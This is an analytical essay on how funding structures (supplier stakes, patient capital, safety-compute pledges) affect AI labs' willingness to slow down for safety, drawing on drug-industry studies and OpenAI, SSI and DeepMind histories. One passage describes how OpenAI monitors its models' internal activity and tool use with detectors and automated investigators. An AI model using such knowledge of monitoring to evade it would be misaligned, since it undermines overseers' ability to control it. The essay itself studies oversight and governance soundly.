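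Under this arrangement, suppliers and public shareholders cannot vote out a chief executive who wants to delay a release, but they also cannot restrain founders who want to release too soon. The trust's directors could step in, but Mowshowitz considers the trust better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety, and notes that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support.

Voting control also doesn't stop the founders from wanting to please investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that reading is fair, the founders adjusted their message for potential investors even though they were about to secure most of the votes.

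Founders can obtain similar control before they have anything to sell. According to press reports from 2025, Mira Murati, the chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab, had a vote on its board that outweighed those of all the other directors combined. The lab had not yet released a product, but investors were competing to fund it. ALZA, by contrast, had about two weeks of cash left when it gave Ciba-Geigy 80% of the votes. The difference fits Lerner and Merges's finding that companies with more money kept more control, though two cases are weak evidence.

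A founder with a majority of votes can refuse an investor's demands but cannot force anyone to finance the next round, which a lab without revenue will need.

### How a supplier gains as a shareholder

A company that sells computing to a lab and also owns shares in it profits both from each chip or hour of cloud capacity the lab buys and from any rise in the lab's value. Some partners also receive a share of the lab's revenue, as Microsoft does from OpenAI, so they earn money from early sales whether or not the lab makes a profit.

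An ordinary shareholder loses when a lab wastes money on computing, but a shareholder that also supplies the computing can gain. Suppose the company renting chips to the illustrative lab owns 5% of it and keeps half of the $150m monthly rent as profit. For every dollar the lab wastes on chips, the supplier gains 50 cents as a seller and loses five cents as a shareholder.

Now suppose the lab wants to switch off those chips for three months while people review a model, and its contract lets it stop paying. The lab would save $450m in rent. The supplier would lose $225m of profit, while its 5% share of the saving would be worth only $22.5m, leaving it $202.5m worse off. The review would have to protect about $4bn of the lab's value before the supplier would gain from it. The other shareholders own 95% of the saving and have no chip sales to lose, so they could support the review for a much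 smaller benefit.

A computing supplier's profit does not depend on what the lab uses the chips for. Safety experiments that need a lot of computing are as good for its sales as training, while slow reviews by human examiners earn it nothing. If the lab must pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, the supplier loses nothing during these reviews. In that case, it gains from the lab's speed mainly through the next contract, which is likely to be larger if the lab grows quickly.

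A supplier without voting rights can still press a lab for speed through its decisions about discounts, who receives scarce chips first and whether to join the next funding round. FTC staff found that some discounts for partner labs were much larger than those cloud companies advertised to the public. A lab that has built its systems around one supplier's chips would also find it costly to move to a more patient supplier.

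Suppliers can also lend to labs. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42bn of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of quarterly rent on chips. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic repaid nothing, $1bn of notes would grow to about $1.31bn in three years.

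If notes like these covered all of the illustrative lab's computing, its cash burn would fall from $180m to $30m a month, and its $4.0bn would last 11 years instead of 22 months. But the lab would take on $1.8bn of debt a year before interest. Three months of safety work would use only $90m of cash but add $450m to its debt. A supplier would take a far greater risk with such a lab than with Anthropic, and would probably demand more control in return.

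A large stake can make a supplier more careful. The first $8bn or so that Amazon invested in Anthropic was worth about $74bn on paper by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). An accident that cut Anthropic's value by a fifth would have cost Amazon nearly $15bn, so Amazon had a strong financial reason to want adequate testing.

Amazon also owns about 5% of OpenAI, and both labs use its Trainium chips. If a safety delay at one lab sends customers to the other, Amazon may keep much of the business, so it has less reason to object to the delay than an investor with shares in only one lab. But if the two labs buy more chips to race each other, Amazon sells more computing to both.

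Labs with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, depend more heavily on suppliers such as Nvidia. Murati's control of the Thinking Machines board would let her postpone a release, but the lab would still need a way to pay for its chips while it waited.

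## Does patient capital remove the pressure to accelerate?

A founder who controls the board can approve a safety delay, but somebody still has to pay for it. Patient capital is money whose provider can wait many years for a return and has no right to withdraw it early. It can come from donors, a rich parent company, or investors who accept that there will be no product for a long time.

Patient capital eases the pressures described so far. Investors who cannot withdraw their money cannot threaten to do so if a release is late. Managers without quarterly targets can spend a year on research that yields no visible results. They can also abandon an approach that proves dangerous, because they have enough money to try another. If the illustrative lab had ten years of cash instead of 22 months, a three-month delay would still cost $540m, but that would be 2.5% of its cash instead of 13.5%. No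 tranche would depend on the date.

Drug companies offer a good test of whether managers with plenty of money do in fact stop failing projects. On the whole, they don't.

### Why a manager with money may carry on

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied how companies decide whether to move a cancer drug from Phase I to Phase II. They start with the decision that would be best for the owners. Let p be the chance that the Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A the amount the company could get by giving the drug up now. The owners gain from the trial if

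**p × X − I ≥ A**

The manager also benefits personally from keeping the project alive. It provides a job, and the manager may have spent years learning things that are useful only for this drug or at this company. If b is the value of that private benefit, the manager goes ahead if

**p × X − I + b ≥ A**

The lowest acceptable chance of success therefore falls from (A + I) ÷ X to (A + I − b) ÷ X. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b can also represent over-optimism, because a manager who sincerely overrates a drug makes the same decision as one protecting a job.

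Cash matters because outside investors do not share the manager's private benefit. A company with cash C must raise the remaining I − C, and investors will provide it only if they expect the drug to earn at least that much. Suppose success is worth $200m, the trial costs $24m, the company could sell the drug now for $6m, and the manager's private benefit is worth $16m.

| Who decides | Condition | Lowest chance of success |
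|---|---|---|
| Owners | $200m × p − $24m ≥ $6m | 15% |
| Manager with $2m in cash, who needs $22m from investors | $200m × p ≥ $22m | 11% |
| Manager with at least $24m in cash | $200m × p − $24m + $16m ≥ $6m | 7% |

At a 7% chance of success, the company spends $24m and gives up a $6m sale for a result worth $14m on average. The owners lose $16m on average, which equals the manager's private benefit. The need to raise money prevents the worst of these trials but not all of them, because new investors care only about getting their own money back.

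Neither rule subtracts harm to people outside the company, so even the owners may go ahead too readily.

### What happened to 235 cancer drugs

Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. They counted a company as young if it had no more than $30m in revenue, usually from partners or contract research, and counted a young company as cash-rich if it had at least $30m in cash. The cash-rich young companies are the closest equivalents to a well-funded AI lab in any of the drug studies.

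| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Moved to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
| Young, less cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Young, cash-rich | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Young companies as a whole advanced 61.4% of their drugs to Phase II. Most of the difference between them and mature companies came from the cash-rich young companies, which had the least need to impress new investors and were the quickest to start the next trial.

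The cash-rich young companies' drugs then did badly in Phase II trials, shrinking tumours in only 4% of patients, compared with about 12% in the mature companies' trials. Guedj and Scharfstein cite an average cost of $23.5m per trial at large companies. At that cost, mature companies would have spent about $67m on Phase II for every drug that reached Phase III, while the cash-rich young companies would have spent $729m.

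Guedj and Scharfstein found little difference in originality between young and mature companies' drugs, and the young companies' few successes sold less. Those drugs averaged $108m in sales in their third year on the market, compared with $204m for mature companies' drugs, though the comparison includes only seven drugs from young companies. Neither originality nor expected earnings, then, seems to have given young companies a good reason to take more chances.

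Larger partners did not impose much discipline either. About 62% of the young companies' drugs were part of an alliance at Phase I, and companies advanced these drugs about as often as those they developed alone. A partner with a say in the research may have its own reasons to want the project to continue.

Guedj and Scharfstein attribute the mature companies' better results to their choice of projects. A senior manager with a dozen drugs can drop one and keep the job, whereas the head of a company with one drug may have nothing left to manage after dropping it. Da Rin and colleagues found that bonuses for progress kept weak drugs in development at large companies too. But a second promising project might do more than another billion dollars to make stopping possible for a lab with a single research programme.

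### How much the cash explains

Guedj and Scharfstein observed companies that already had different amounts of cash, so they cannot prove that the money changed managers' decisions. Some companies probably raised money because they had already decided to run a Phase II trial. Others may have had unusually optimistic managers who judged drugs poorly but were good at persuading investors.

The 3.2% figure is also fragile because it represents one drug out of 31 and leaves out any drug that took more than three years to reach Phase III. When Guedj and Scharfstein used a method that accounts for drugs advancing later, the cash-rich and cash-poor young companies looked similar at that stage, and both did much worse than mature companies. The result for the earlier step held up better. Cash-rich young companies entered Phase II at more than twice the rate of mature companies. Young companies with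 less cash entered at a rate 24% higher than mature companies, a difference that could be due to chance.

The sample excludes 65 drugs owned by unlisted companies, many of which probably had venture investors. Guedj and Scharfstein expect that such investors could either stop weak projects by withholding the next payment or push them forward to prepare the company for a stock market listing. This gap matters because most AI labs without revenue are unlisted.

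The most important limitation is that the study measured whether tumours shrank. It cannot show whether cash-rich companies exposed patients to more danger, and regulators would have limited their freedom to do so. But it suggests that ample cash could let an AI lab carry on despite bad news. Suppose a lab learns after two years that it cannot reliably control the kind of model it is building. If it needed new money, it would have to explain this to investors, some of whom might refuse to invest. If it had ten years of cash, its founders could continue without asking them.

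### When extra money leads to bolder research

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, found a more encouraging effect of money. They studied how drug companies responded when their expected profits suddenly rose. In 2003 the United States passed a law creating Medicare Part D, which expanded public insurance for older people's prescription drugs. Companies gained more if their drugs for older people still had years of patent protection left.

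Krieger and colleagues compared companies that sold the same share of their drugs to older people and had the same average time left on their patents. The companies differed in whether their long-lasting patents happened to cover the drugs for older people. This let them separate the effect of having more money from the effect of a growing market.

A drug counted as more novel the less its chemical structure resembled those of earlier drugs. The cholesterol drug Zocor, for example, shared 82% of its structure with the earlier drug Mevacor. Novel drugs were riskier investments. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty made approval 24% less likely but raised the estimated value of the drug's patents by about 10%.

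Companies that gained from the new law developed more novel drugs but few additional close copies of existing ones. Many of the new drugs were for children and young adults, which suggests the companies weren't simply pursuing older customers. Krieger and colleagues conclude that companies had been avoiding bold projects for fear of running short of money later. They also reject the idea that managers were just expanding their companies for their own benefit, because the additional drugs had more valuable patents.

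Listed companies that had held little cash before the law responded, but those that already had large reserves did not. So money can reduce excessive caution up to a point, beyond which more money may not reduce it further.

These results are compatible with the evidence on cancer drugs because the two studies covered different decisions. Krieger and colleagues studied which projects companies started, and many of those companies had other products and steady revenue. Guedj and Scharfstein studied whether companies stopped projects after early tests, and the companies that did worst had few or no alternatives. Money seems to make managers more willing to start uncertain projects but not more willing to stop them.

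Patient money could help an AI lab most by funding the long-term safety research that investors with an approaching deadline, like those Li and colleagues studied, might drop. It could equally fund an untried way of building powerful models. Such a design could lose the company's money, as a bold project could in the drug study, and it may also have dangers that nobody has learned to test for.

### Safe Superintelligence's promise and its money

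Safe Superintelligence comes closest to a deliberate trial of patient capital at an AI lab. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, the company promised that its business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Its only product would be a safe superintelligence, with no product cycles before it. Hetzner (2024) pointed out that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills or repay its investors.

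In the same statement, the founders said they planned to advance their models' abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They wanted protection from customers' demands, but they also had their own reasons to move quickly.

Investors accepted these terms eagerly. The company raised $1bn in September 2024 at a $5bn valuation. By February 2025 it was seeking more than $1bn at a valuation above $30bn, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*. It raised $2bn that April at a $32bn valuation. Nvidia reportedly invested $5bn in July 2026, bringing the total raised to about $8bn by FutureSearch's count. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a PitchBook figure of more than $7bn, and other published totals range from $3bn to $14.1bn. The $3bn total was correct until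 the Nvidia deal, and FutureSearch considers the $14.1bn total a fabrication.

As the company's valuation rises, investors expect more of it, even if nobody sets a deadline. Ignoring later share issues, an investor who bought at a $5bn valuation makes ten times their money if the company becomes worth $50bn. One who bought at $32bn needs it to be worth $320bn for the same return. Selling new shares below the last price would reduce the value of holdings owned by staff and earlier investors, so managers have a reason to show progress before they next need money.

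So far, the company has behaved much as it promised. In 2025 it reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy it, which would have let its investors cash out early. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever replied that it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

### Why Sutskever became more willing to release early

In the same conversation, Patel asked whether the company still planned to build superintelligence before releasing anything. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He still saw an advantage in avoiding the market's "rat race", in which companies have to make difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because there was value in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

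Sutskever came to put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He argued that people, including most AI researchers, cannot properly imagine systems that do not yet exist, so a demonstration would persuade them of the danger more than descriptions do. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever answered that even a company going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually.

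A lab that sells nothing avoids pressure from customers, but it also learns nothing from them, which is an important objection to patience. If it keeps its models secret for six years, its first public release will be much more powerful than the models other labs learned from. Releasing a weaker model early could improve safety, but it would also bring in money, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason led to the release.

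The timing suggests that the Nvidia deal did not cause Sutskever's change of mind. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) appeared on the day Patel released the conversation, eight months before Nvidia's investment. The company did have competitors and investors throughout, though Sutskever did not say that either had influenced him.

### From careful research to ten times the computing

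Sutskever also told Patel that good research does not need the most computing possible. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, used no more than 64 chips of the 2017 generation in any one experiment. He added that larger companies use much of their computing to serve customers and much of their research to develop product features, so their advantage in computing for research was smaller than it looked. Patel objected that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI spent $5bn to $6bn a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever replied that those companies spread their computing over many more lines of work.

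By July 2026 the company said its research was now worth scaling and announced that Nvidia's money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months," as Dina reports. Nvidia said the partnership was meant to rapidly accelerate the company's growth, and that it had gained rare access to the lab's closely guarded research before investing.

The company had taken two years to reach this point without selling anything, as patient investors are supposed to allow. But those investors did not prevent it from scaling up sharply once Sutskever believed the research worked. The company has published none of its research, so nobody outside it and its backers can check whether its safety work kept up.

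SSI's investors may also be less patient than they seemed. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported an estimate that some were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said publicly that the company would launch its first model within days. The report did not name an investor as the source of the estimate, and the launch did not happen, so both claims deserve caution.

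The company had still released nothing by 14 November, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch put the chance of it showing anything before the end of the year at 5%. If investors did press for a launch in August, Sutskever resisted them. That is good evidence that he could delay a release for safety reasons, but it doesn't show whether he would delay training.

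### OpenAI's years as a charity

OpenAI began with even more patient capital. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1bn in pledges from donors who could expect neither profit nor repayment. OpenAI hoped that, without shareholders to satisfy, it could concentrate on what was good for humanity.

OpenAI's founders felt competitive pressure from the start, without any donor having to create it. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman argued that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be better if Google did not get there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

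The pledges were also worth much less than they appeared. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had received less than $45m from Musk and more than $90m from other donors. The total, roughly $135m, would pay the illustrative lab's bills for about three weeks. By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that computing would require billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Later that year, Musk withheld money during an argument over who would control a planned for-profit company, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, paid for salaries and operations. A donor who withholds pledged money can cause the same cash crisis as an investor who refuses to pay a tranche.

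OpenAI's donors had not demanded a return or a product, but its leaders wanted to build larger models than donations could pay for. So in March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1bn that July.

OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in this period does support the case for patience. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of the text-generating model because it feared that people would use it to produce false news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI had no products to sell, so it lost no sales by waiting. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but the delay let OpenAI and others study how people used the smaller versions.

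### DeepMind before and after Google

DeepMind had a different kind of patient investor in Google. Its founders started the company in London in 2010 with money from venture funds and wealthy individuals, including Peter Thiel, Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Google bought it in January 2014 for a price that press reports put between $400m and $650m. The sale gave DeepMind far more computing power, and its founders no longer had to raise another round. They also got Google to promise an ethics board, whose members Google never made public.

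Google then paid for years of losses. DeepMind's British accounts show a loss of £477m for 2019, and its parent company cancelled about £1.1bn of its debt that year. Its revenue came from other companies in the same group. Few venture funds would have accepted losses of that size for so long. Google's support allowed DeepMind to work on problems with no quick commercial use, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, where it made its breakthrough in 2020 after about four years of work. DeepMind also published research on AI safety.

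But a single rich owner can change all its priorities at once. According to the Wall Street Journal, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combined team would build more capable systems safely and would significantly accelerate progress.

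Google had been patient with DeepMind for nine years when ChatGPT made speed more valuable to Google's main business. DeepMind was not short of money in 2023, so its merger with Google Brain that year shows that a parent company's patience can end for reasons unrelated to the lab's own finances. The merger does not prove that safety work suffered, and a large company can still postpone a release.

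### Deadlines that patient investors can remove

A lab can avoid a venture fund's deadline by raising money from donors, a parent company or an investor that never has to return money to others. Safe Superintelligence has only partly done this, since its backers include venture firms such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. FutureSearch expects the lab to reach a frontier-class model in about April 2031. A ten-year fund that started in 2024 and invested that year would then have only about three years left. The fund could sell its shares to a more patient investor, but the buyer would want to know what the lab had achieved.

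Patient money can also remove the pressure to refinance if it covers the lab's future plans as well as its present ones. OpenAI's donors might have funded a small research group for decades, but they could not fund what its leaders decided to build in 2017. A lab that wants to stay independent of new investors therefore has to choose its backers carefully and limit its computing, and a tenfold expansion within a year makes that harder.

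### Pressures that remain in a well-funded lab

Staff often cannot wait as long as investors. An employee who owns 0.1% of a lab valued at $32bn has shares worth $32m on paper but may have no way to sell them. A competitor can offer cash, or shares that are easier to sell. Safe Superintelligence lost Gross, then its chief executive, to Meta in 2025. A lab can arrange for investors to buy some of its employees' shares, but the sale needs an agreed price, and demonstrating progress raises that price. The employees responsible for finding and reporting safety problems may own such shares too.

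Chips lose value while a lab waits, even if its investors are patient. Suppose a lab buys $5bn of chips and expects to use them for five years. They lose about $1bn of value a year, so leaving them idle for three months wastes about $250m. The lab can use them for safety experiments or rent them out, but its managers will be tempted to start the next training run instead. Globes expects much of Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence to return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Money spent that way can't be held in reserve for a long delay.

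Any lab can lose value to competitors while it waits. If each month of delay reduced the value of a $20bn lab by 1%, its owners would lose $200m a month, more than the illustrative lab spends. More cash would not reduce that loss. Sutskever told Patel that he expected fierce competitors to start working together on safety as AI became visibly more powerful, and governments and the public to want to act. Cooperation between labs and action by governments and the public would help ease the competitive pressure, which a single lab's investors cannot remove.

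The founders' ambition may be the hardest pressure to reduce. In Guedj and Scharfstein's rule, it is part of b, the private benefit of carrying on. A founder who has promised to build the first safe superintelligence has a lot to lose by admitting that the chosen approach is unsafe. The investors most willing to wait usually trust the founder's judgement, so they may be the last to insist on stopping.

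## Why a promised safety budget is hard to hold a lab to

A lab can promise to spend a fixed share of its resources on safety, which should make it harder for investors or managers to cut safety work later. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a research team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

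Later, the same announcement worded the promise differently, saying OpenAI would devote the computing "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which means getting superintelligent systems to do what people intend. OpenAI called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which the company revised every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused.

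All six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Some feared losing their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take them back from former employees who criticised it. (Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the agreements.) But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

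In July 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to set aside computing for safety and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. It did not say how much computing any safety team had received. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman described the promise as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company".

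The 2023 announcement did mention other teams, which supports part of this reply. But it also said the new work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count that existing work towards the 20%.

### What the 20% could mean

Journalists disagreed about what the promise meant as soon as OpenAI made it. The South China Morning Post understood it as a fifth of the computing that OpenAI would secure over the next four years, while The Decoder understood it as a fifth of what the company had already secured. The team did not know how OpenAI would spread the computing over time. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

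These differences amount to large sums of money. Suppose the illustrative lab makes the same promise while renting chips on terms like Reflection's, at $150m a month for 42 months with 90 days' notice. It already spends $12m a month on computing for safety.

| What the lab counts | A fifth of it | Per month over four years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 42-month contract | $1.26bn | $26.3m |
| Only the three months it cannot cancel | $90m | $1.9m |
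| Whatever it uses, at today's rate, for four years | $1.44bn | $30m |

If the lab counts only the three months, it can cut its safety computing by 84% and still keep its promise. If it fixes safety computing at today's $30m a month and then expands its total computing tenfold, as Safe Superintelligence planned to do within a year, safety will receive 2% of the new total.

A lab without revenue may also close before it does the promised work. The illustrative lab has cash for 22 months but could leave most of the safety computing to the fourth year. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise as worded, although it has disbanded the team it created to lead the work. Its announcement also didn't name anyone outside the company who would check the amount of computing.

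### A newer figure of 20%

OpenAI published another 20% safety figure in August 2026. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, monitoring takes compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than training it. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

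OpenAI required this monitoring when its more capable models used tools in certain kinds of training and testing, and whenever its newest model, Astra, used tools, so the 20% applies to only part of the company's computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* shortened this to a 20% overhead on safety monitoring, which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of all computing. If $50m of the illustrative lab's monthly computing were monitored inference, monitoring would cost $10m, or 6.7% of its computing bill.

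Monitoring covers the models a lab is running now, whereas the work OpenAI described in 2023 was its Superalignment team's research on how to control future ones. A lab that promises 20% for "safety" in general can count both. Its monitoring bill rises as staff and customers use its models more, so the lab can meet the quota without funding any new research.

Some expensive safety measures don't show up in a budget. OpenAI paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks that summer while it improved security, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold for longer. A two-week standstill would cost the illustrative lab $84m, but its accounts would show no increase in safety spending.

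### Research that serves two purposes

A lab can also meet a spending target by relabelling work it was going to do anyway. It has plenty of room to do this because safety research overlaps with general AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress".

One of Pachocki's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model towards the ones they prefer. It made early AI assistants both better behaved and good enough to sell, so an accountant could honestly record its cost as either safety or product development.

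The same is true of OpenAI's larger plans. The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person. By September 2026, OpenAI's first priority was an automated AI researcher that would help with alignment, among other things. The two kinds of researcher need such similar skills that a manager with a safety quota to fill could describe most of the newer project as safety work.

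The illustrative lab spends 8% of its computing on safety. It could report 20% without running any additional experiments by relabelling 13% of its other computing, worth $18m a month, as safety work. To challenge this, an auditor would have to judge the purpose of each training run, and the people best able to explain that purpose work for the lab.

A very strict definition of safety spending, one that counted only research with no commercial use, would exclude a safety method once it worked well enough for the lab to put it in a product.

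### When only one of two tasks can be measured

A lab can misstate its work by relabelling it, and rewards can also change the work itself. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks, a stronger reward for that task can reduce the effort that goes into the other, even if the worker likes both.

Take a research manager who spends *a* hours a week on training and *s* hours on safety. The lab pays a bonus of *w* dollars for each hour's worth of progress in training, which it can measure with test scores. It has no comparable measure for safety. The manager chooses the hours that give the highest value of:

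**w × a + 300 × (a + s) − 5 × (a² + s² + a × s)**

The first term is the bonus and the second is the manager's satisfaction from the work. The third is fatigue, which grows faster as the hours add up. Because the fatigue term includes *a* × *s*, an hour of either task makes the other more tiring. The manager's best choice of safety hours is 30 − *a*/2, so every two extra hours of training reduce safety work by one hour.

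The last two columns show what the week's work is worth before pay, if an hour of training is worth $200.

| Bonus per training hour | Training hours | Safety hours | Value if a safety hour is worth $200 | Value if a safety hour is worth $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| $75 | 30 | 15 | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| $150 | 40 | 10 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| $300 | 60 | 0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

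When the calculation includes the manager's fatigue, the best bonus is the value of a training hour minus half the value of a safety hour. If each is worth $200, the bonus is $100. If the safety hour is worth $600 instead, the formula gives a negative number, and the lab should pay a flat salary with no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom's full model lowers the bonus further when the measure is unreliable and the manager dislikes risk.

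An hour of safety work may be worth less to the owners than to the public, because most of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. If it is worth $200 to the owners and $600 to everyone together, the owners would choose the $100 bonus, and safety work would drop from 20 hours to about 13. A capability milestone affects the managers of a lab without revenue in the same way as this bonus.

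The result holds only if the two tasks compete for effort. If safety work made training easier, a bonus for training would increase both. This was probably true of human feedback, because a lab that wanted to sell an assistant also had a reason to make it behave well. Commercial pressure may therefore support safety research that improves products while drawing people away from other safety research.

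A lab can assign safety and product work to different people, as OpenAI did when it set up the Superalignment team. But the team took its chips from the same pool as everyone else, and the executives who divided the pool were still responsible for both. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### How drug companies guarded against diverted money

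Drug companies that pay smaller firms for research have the same trouble finding out where their money goes. In *Contractibility and Contract Design in Strategic Alliances*, Lerner and Malmendier (2003) examined 584 biotechnology alliance contracts and interviewed executives. A major worry was that researchers would take money for one project and spend their time on another.

The researchers had several reasons to do so. Another alliance might pay better, or the firm might be developing a drug of its own and would keep all the profit. Some firms had sold several partners the rights to one compound, each for a different disease, so it was hard to tell which project an experiment belonged to. Many researchers also came from universities and preferred more fundamental questions, or wanted to publish before their partner was ready.

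A funder may see that the researchers have drifted to other work but be unable to prove it in court. Lerner and Malmendier found that many contracts dealt with this by giving the funder an unconditional right to end the alliance and take over the rights to the research, so it did not have to prove anything. The contract could also make the funder pay the researchers when it left, to discourage it from ending a good project just to get the results cheaply.

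The table uses invented figures to show what the funder would gain from each decision if it had $40m left to pay.

| Funder's decision | Researchers did the agreed work | Researchers did other work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and pay the $40m | $60m | $10m |
| End the deal with no termination payment | $70m | $30m |
| End the deal and pay $15m | $55m | $15m |

With no termination payment, the funder does better by ending the deal whether or not the researchers did the agreed work, so doing the work gives them no protection. With a payment of $15m, the funder continues if they did the work and ends the deal if they did not. Any payment between $10m and $20m has this effect.

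Funders took these rights mainly when the two sides could not name the leading drug candidate in advance, and the pattern was strongest among the firms with the least money. When the two sides could describe the research, they wrote it into the contract instead. Long-term safety research is also hard to describe in advance.

The solution works only if the funder wants the research. A drug company can take over an abandoned drug and finish it, whereas an investor who ended a lab's safety programme would receive some half-finished methods and might have no access to the unreleased models needed to test them. The investor might also be glad to save the money. The threat of ending the programme would then do little to deter managers who wanted the chips for training. In OpenAI's case, no outside funder had bought the promised research.

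### Why eight board seats were not enough for Ciba-Geigy

Ciba-Geigy's eight seats on ALZA's board did not enable it to direct the research. According to Lerner and Malmendier, the company also had extensive rights to information, and review boards full of its own representatives could guide 90% of ALZA's research.

ALZA kept running its own projects and formed other alliances around technologies outside the joint programme. The two companies argued about what ALZA's scientists should work on, and the alliance failed mostly because of conflicts over one project subsidising another.

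An investor with a majority on the illustrative lab's board would know that the lab had set aside $12m a month for safety computing, but directors are not present when scientists decide what to work on. To find out which experiments the money had paid for, the investor would have to ask the staff who ran them.

### Computing hours, staff and outside tests

Labs can track their computing closely. The Next Web describes a chart from OpenAI showing how many chips it assigned to different classes of model. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems in August 2026, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the number working on other classes rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, which implies the total dropped by only about 2%. A company that can produce this chart can also report how many chips its safety teams use.

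A promised safety budget is hard to enforce because it is difficult to decide what should count toward it. A lab can include training runs that serve both safety and capabilities work, or report the chips it assigned to the safety team instead of those the team was able to use. It can also give the team older chips, since an hour on an old chip counts as much as an hour on a new one unless the report adjusts for speed. If the lab reports only once a quarter, it can lend the team many chips in the last week to meet its target.

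Named staff are harder to fake than a budget, because outsiders notice when well-known researchers leave. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the company dissolved her team at the end of 2024 and let its members look for other jobs there (Piedmont Exedra). She found none focused on the work she wanted to do, and left.

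But a count of safety staff would have missed the Superalignment team's main complaint, because the team still had about 25 members while managers were refusing its requests for chips. If the illustrative lab cut all its safety computing but kept every safety researcher, its safety spending would fall by two thirds and its headcount wouldn't change. A lab can also inflate the count by giving product engineers a safety title.

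Headcounts are becoming less informative as AI does more of the work. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, according to The Next Web. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. A safety researcher without a similar allowance would still count as one person in a headcount but get much less done.

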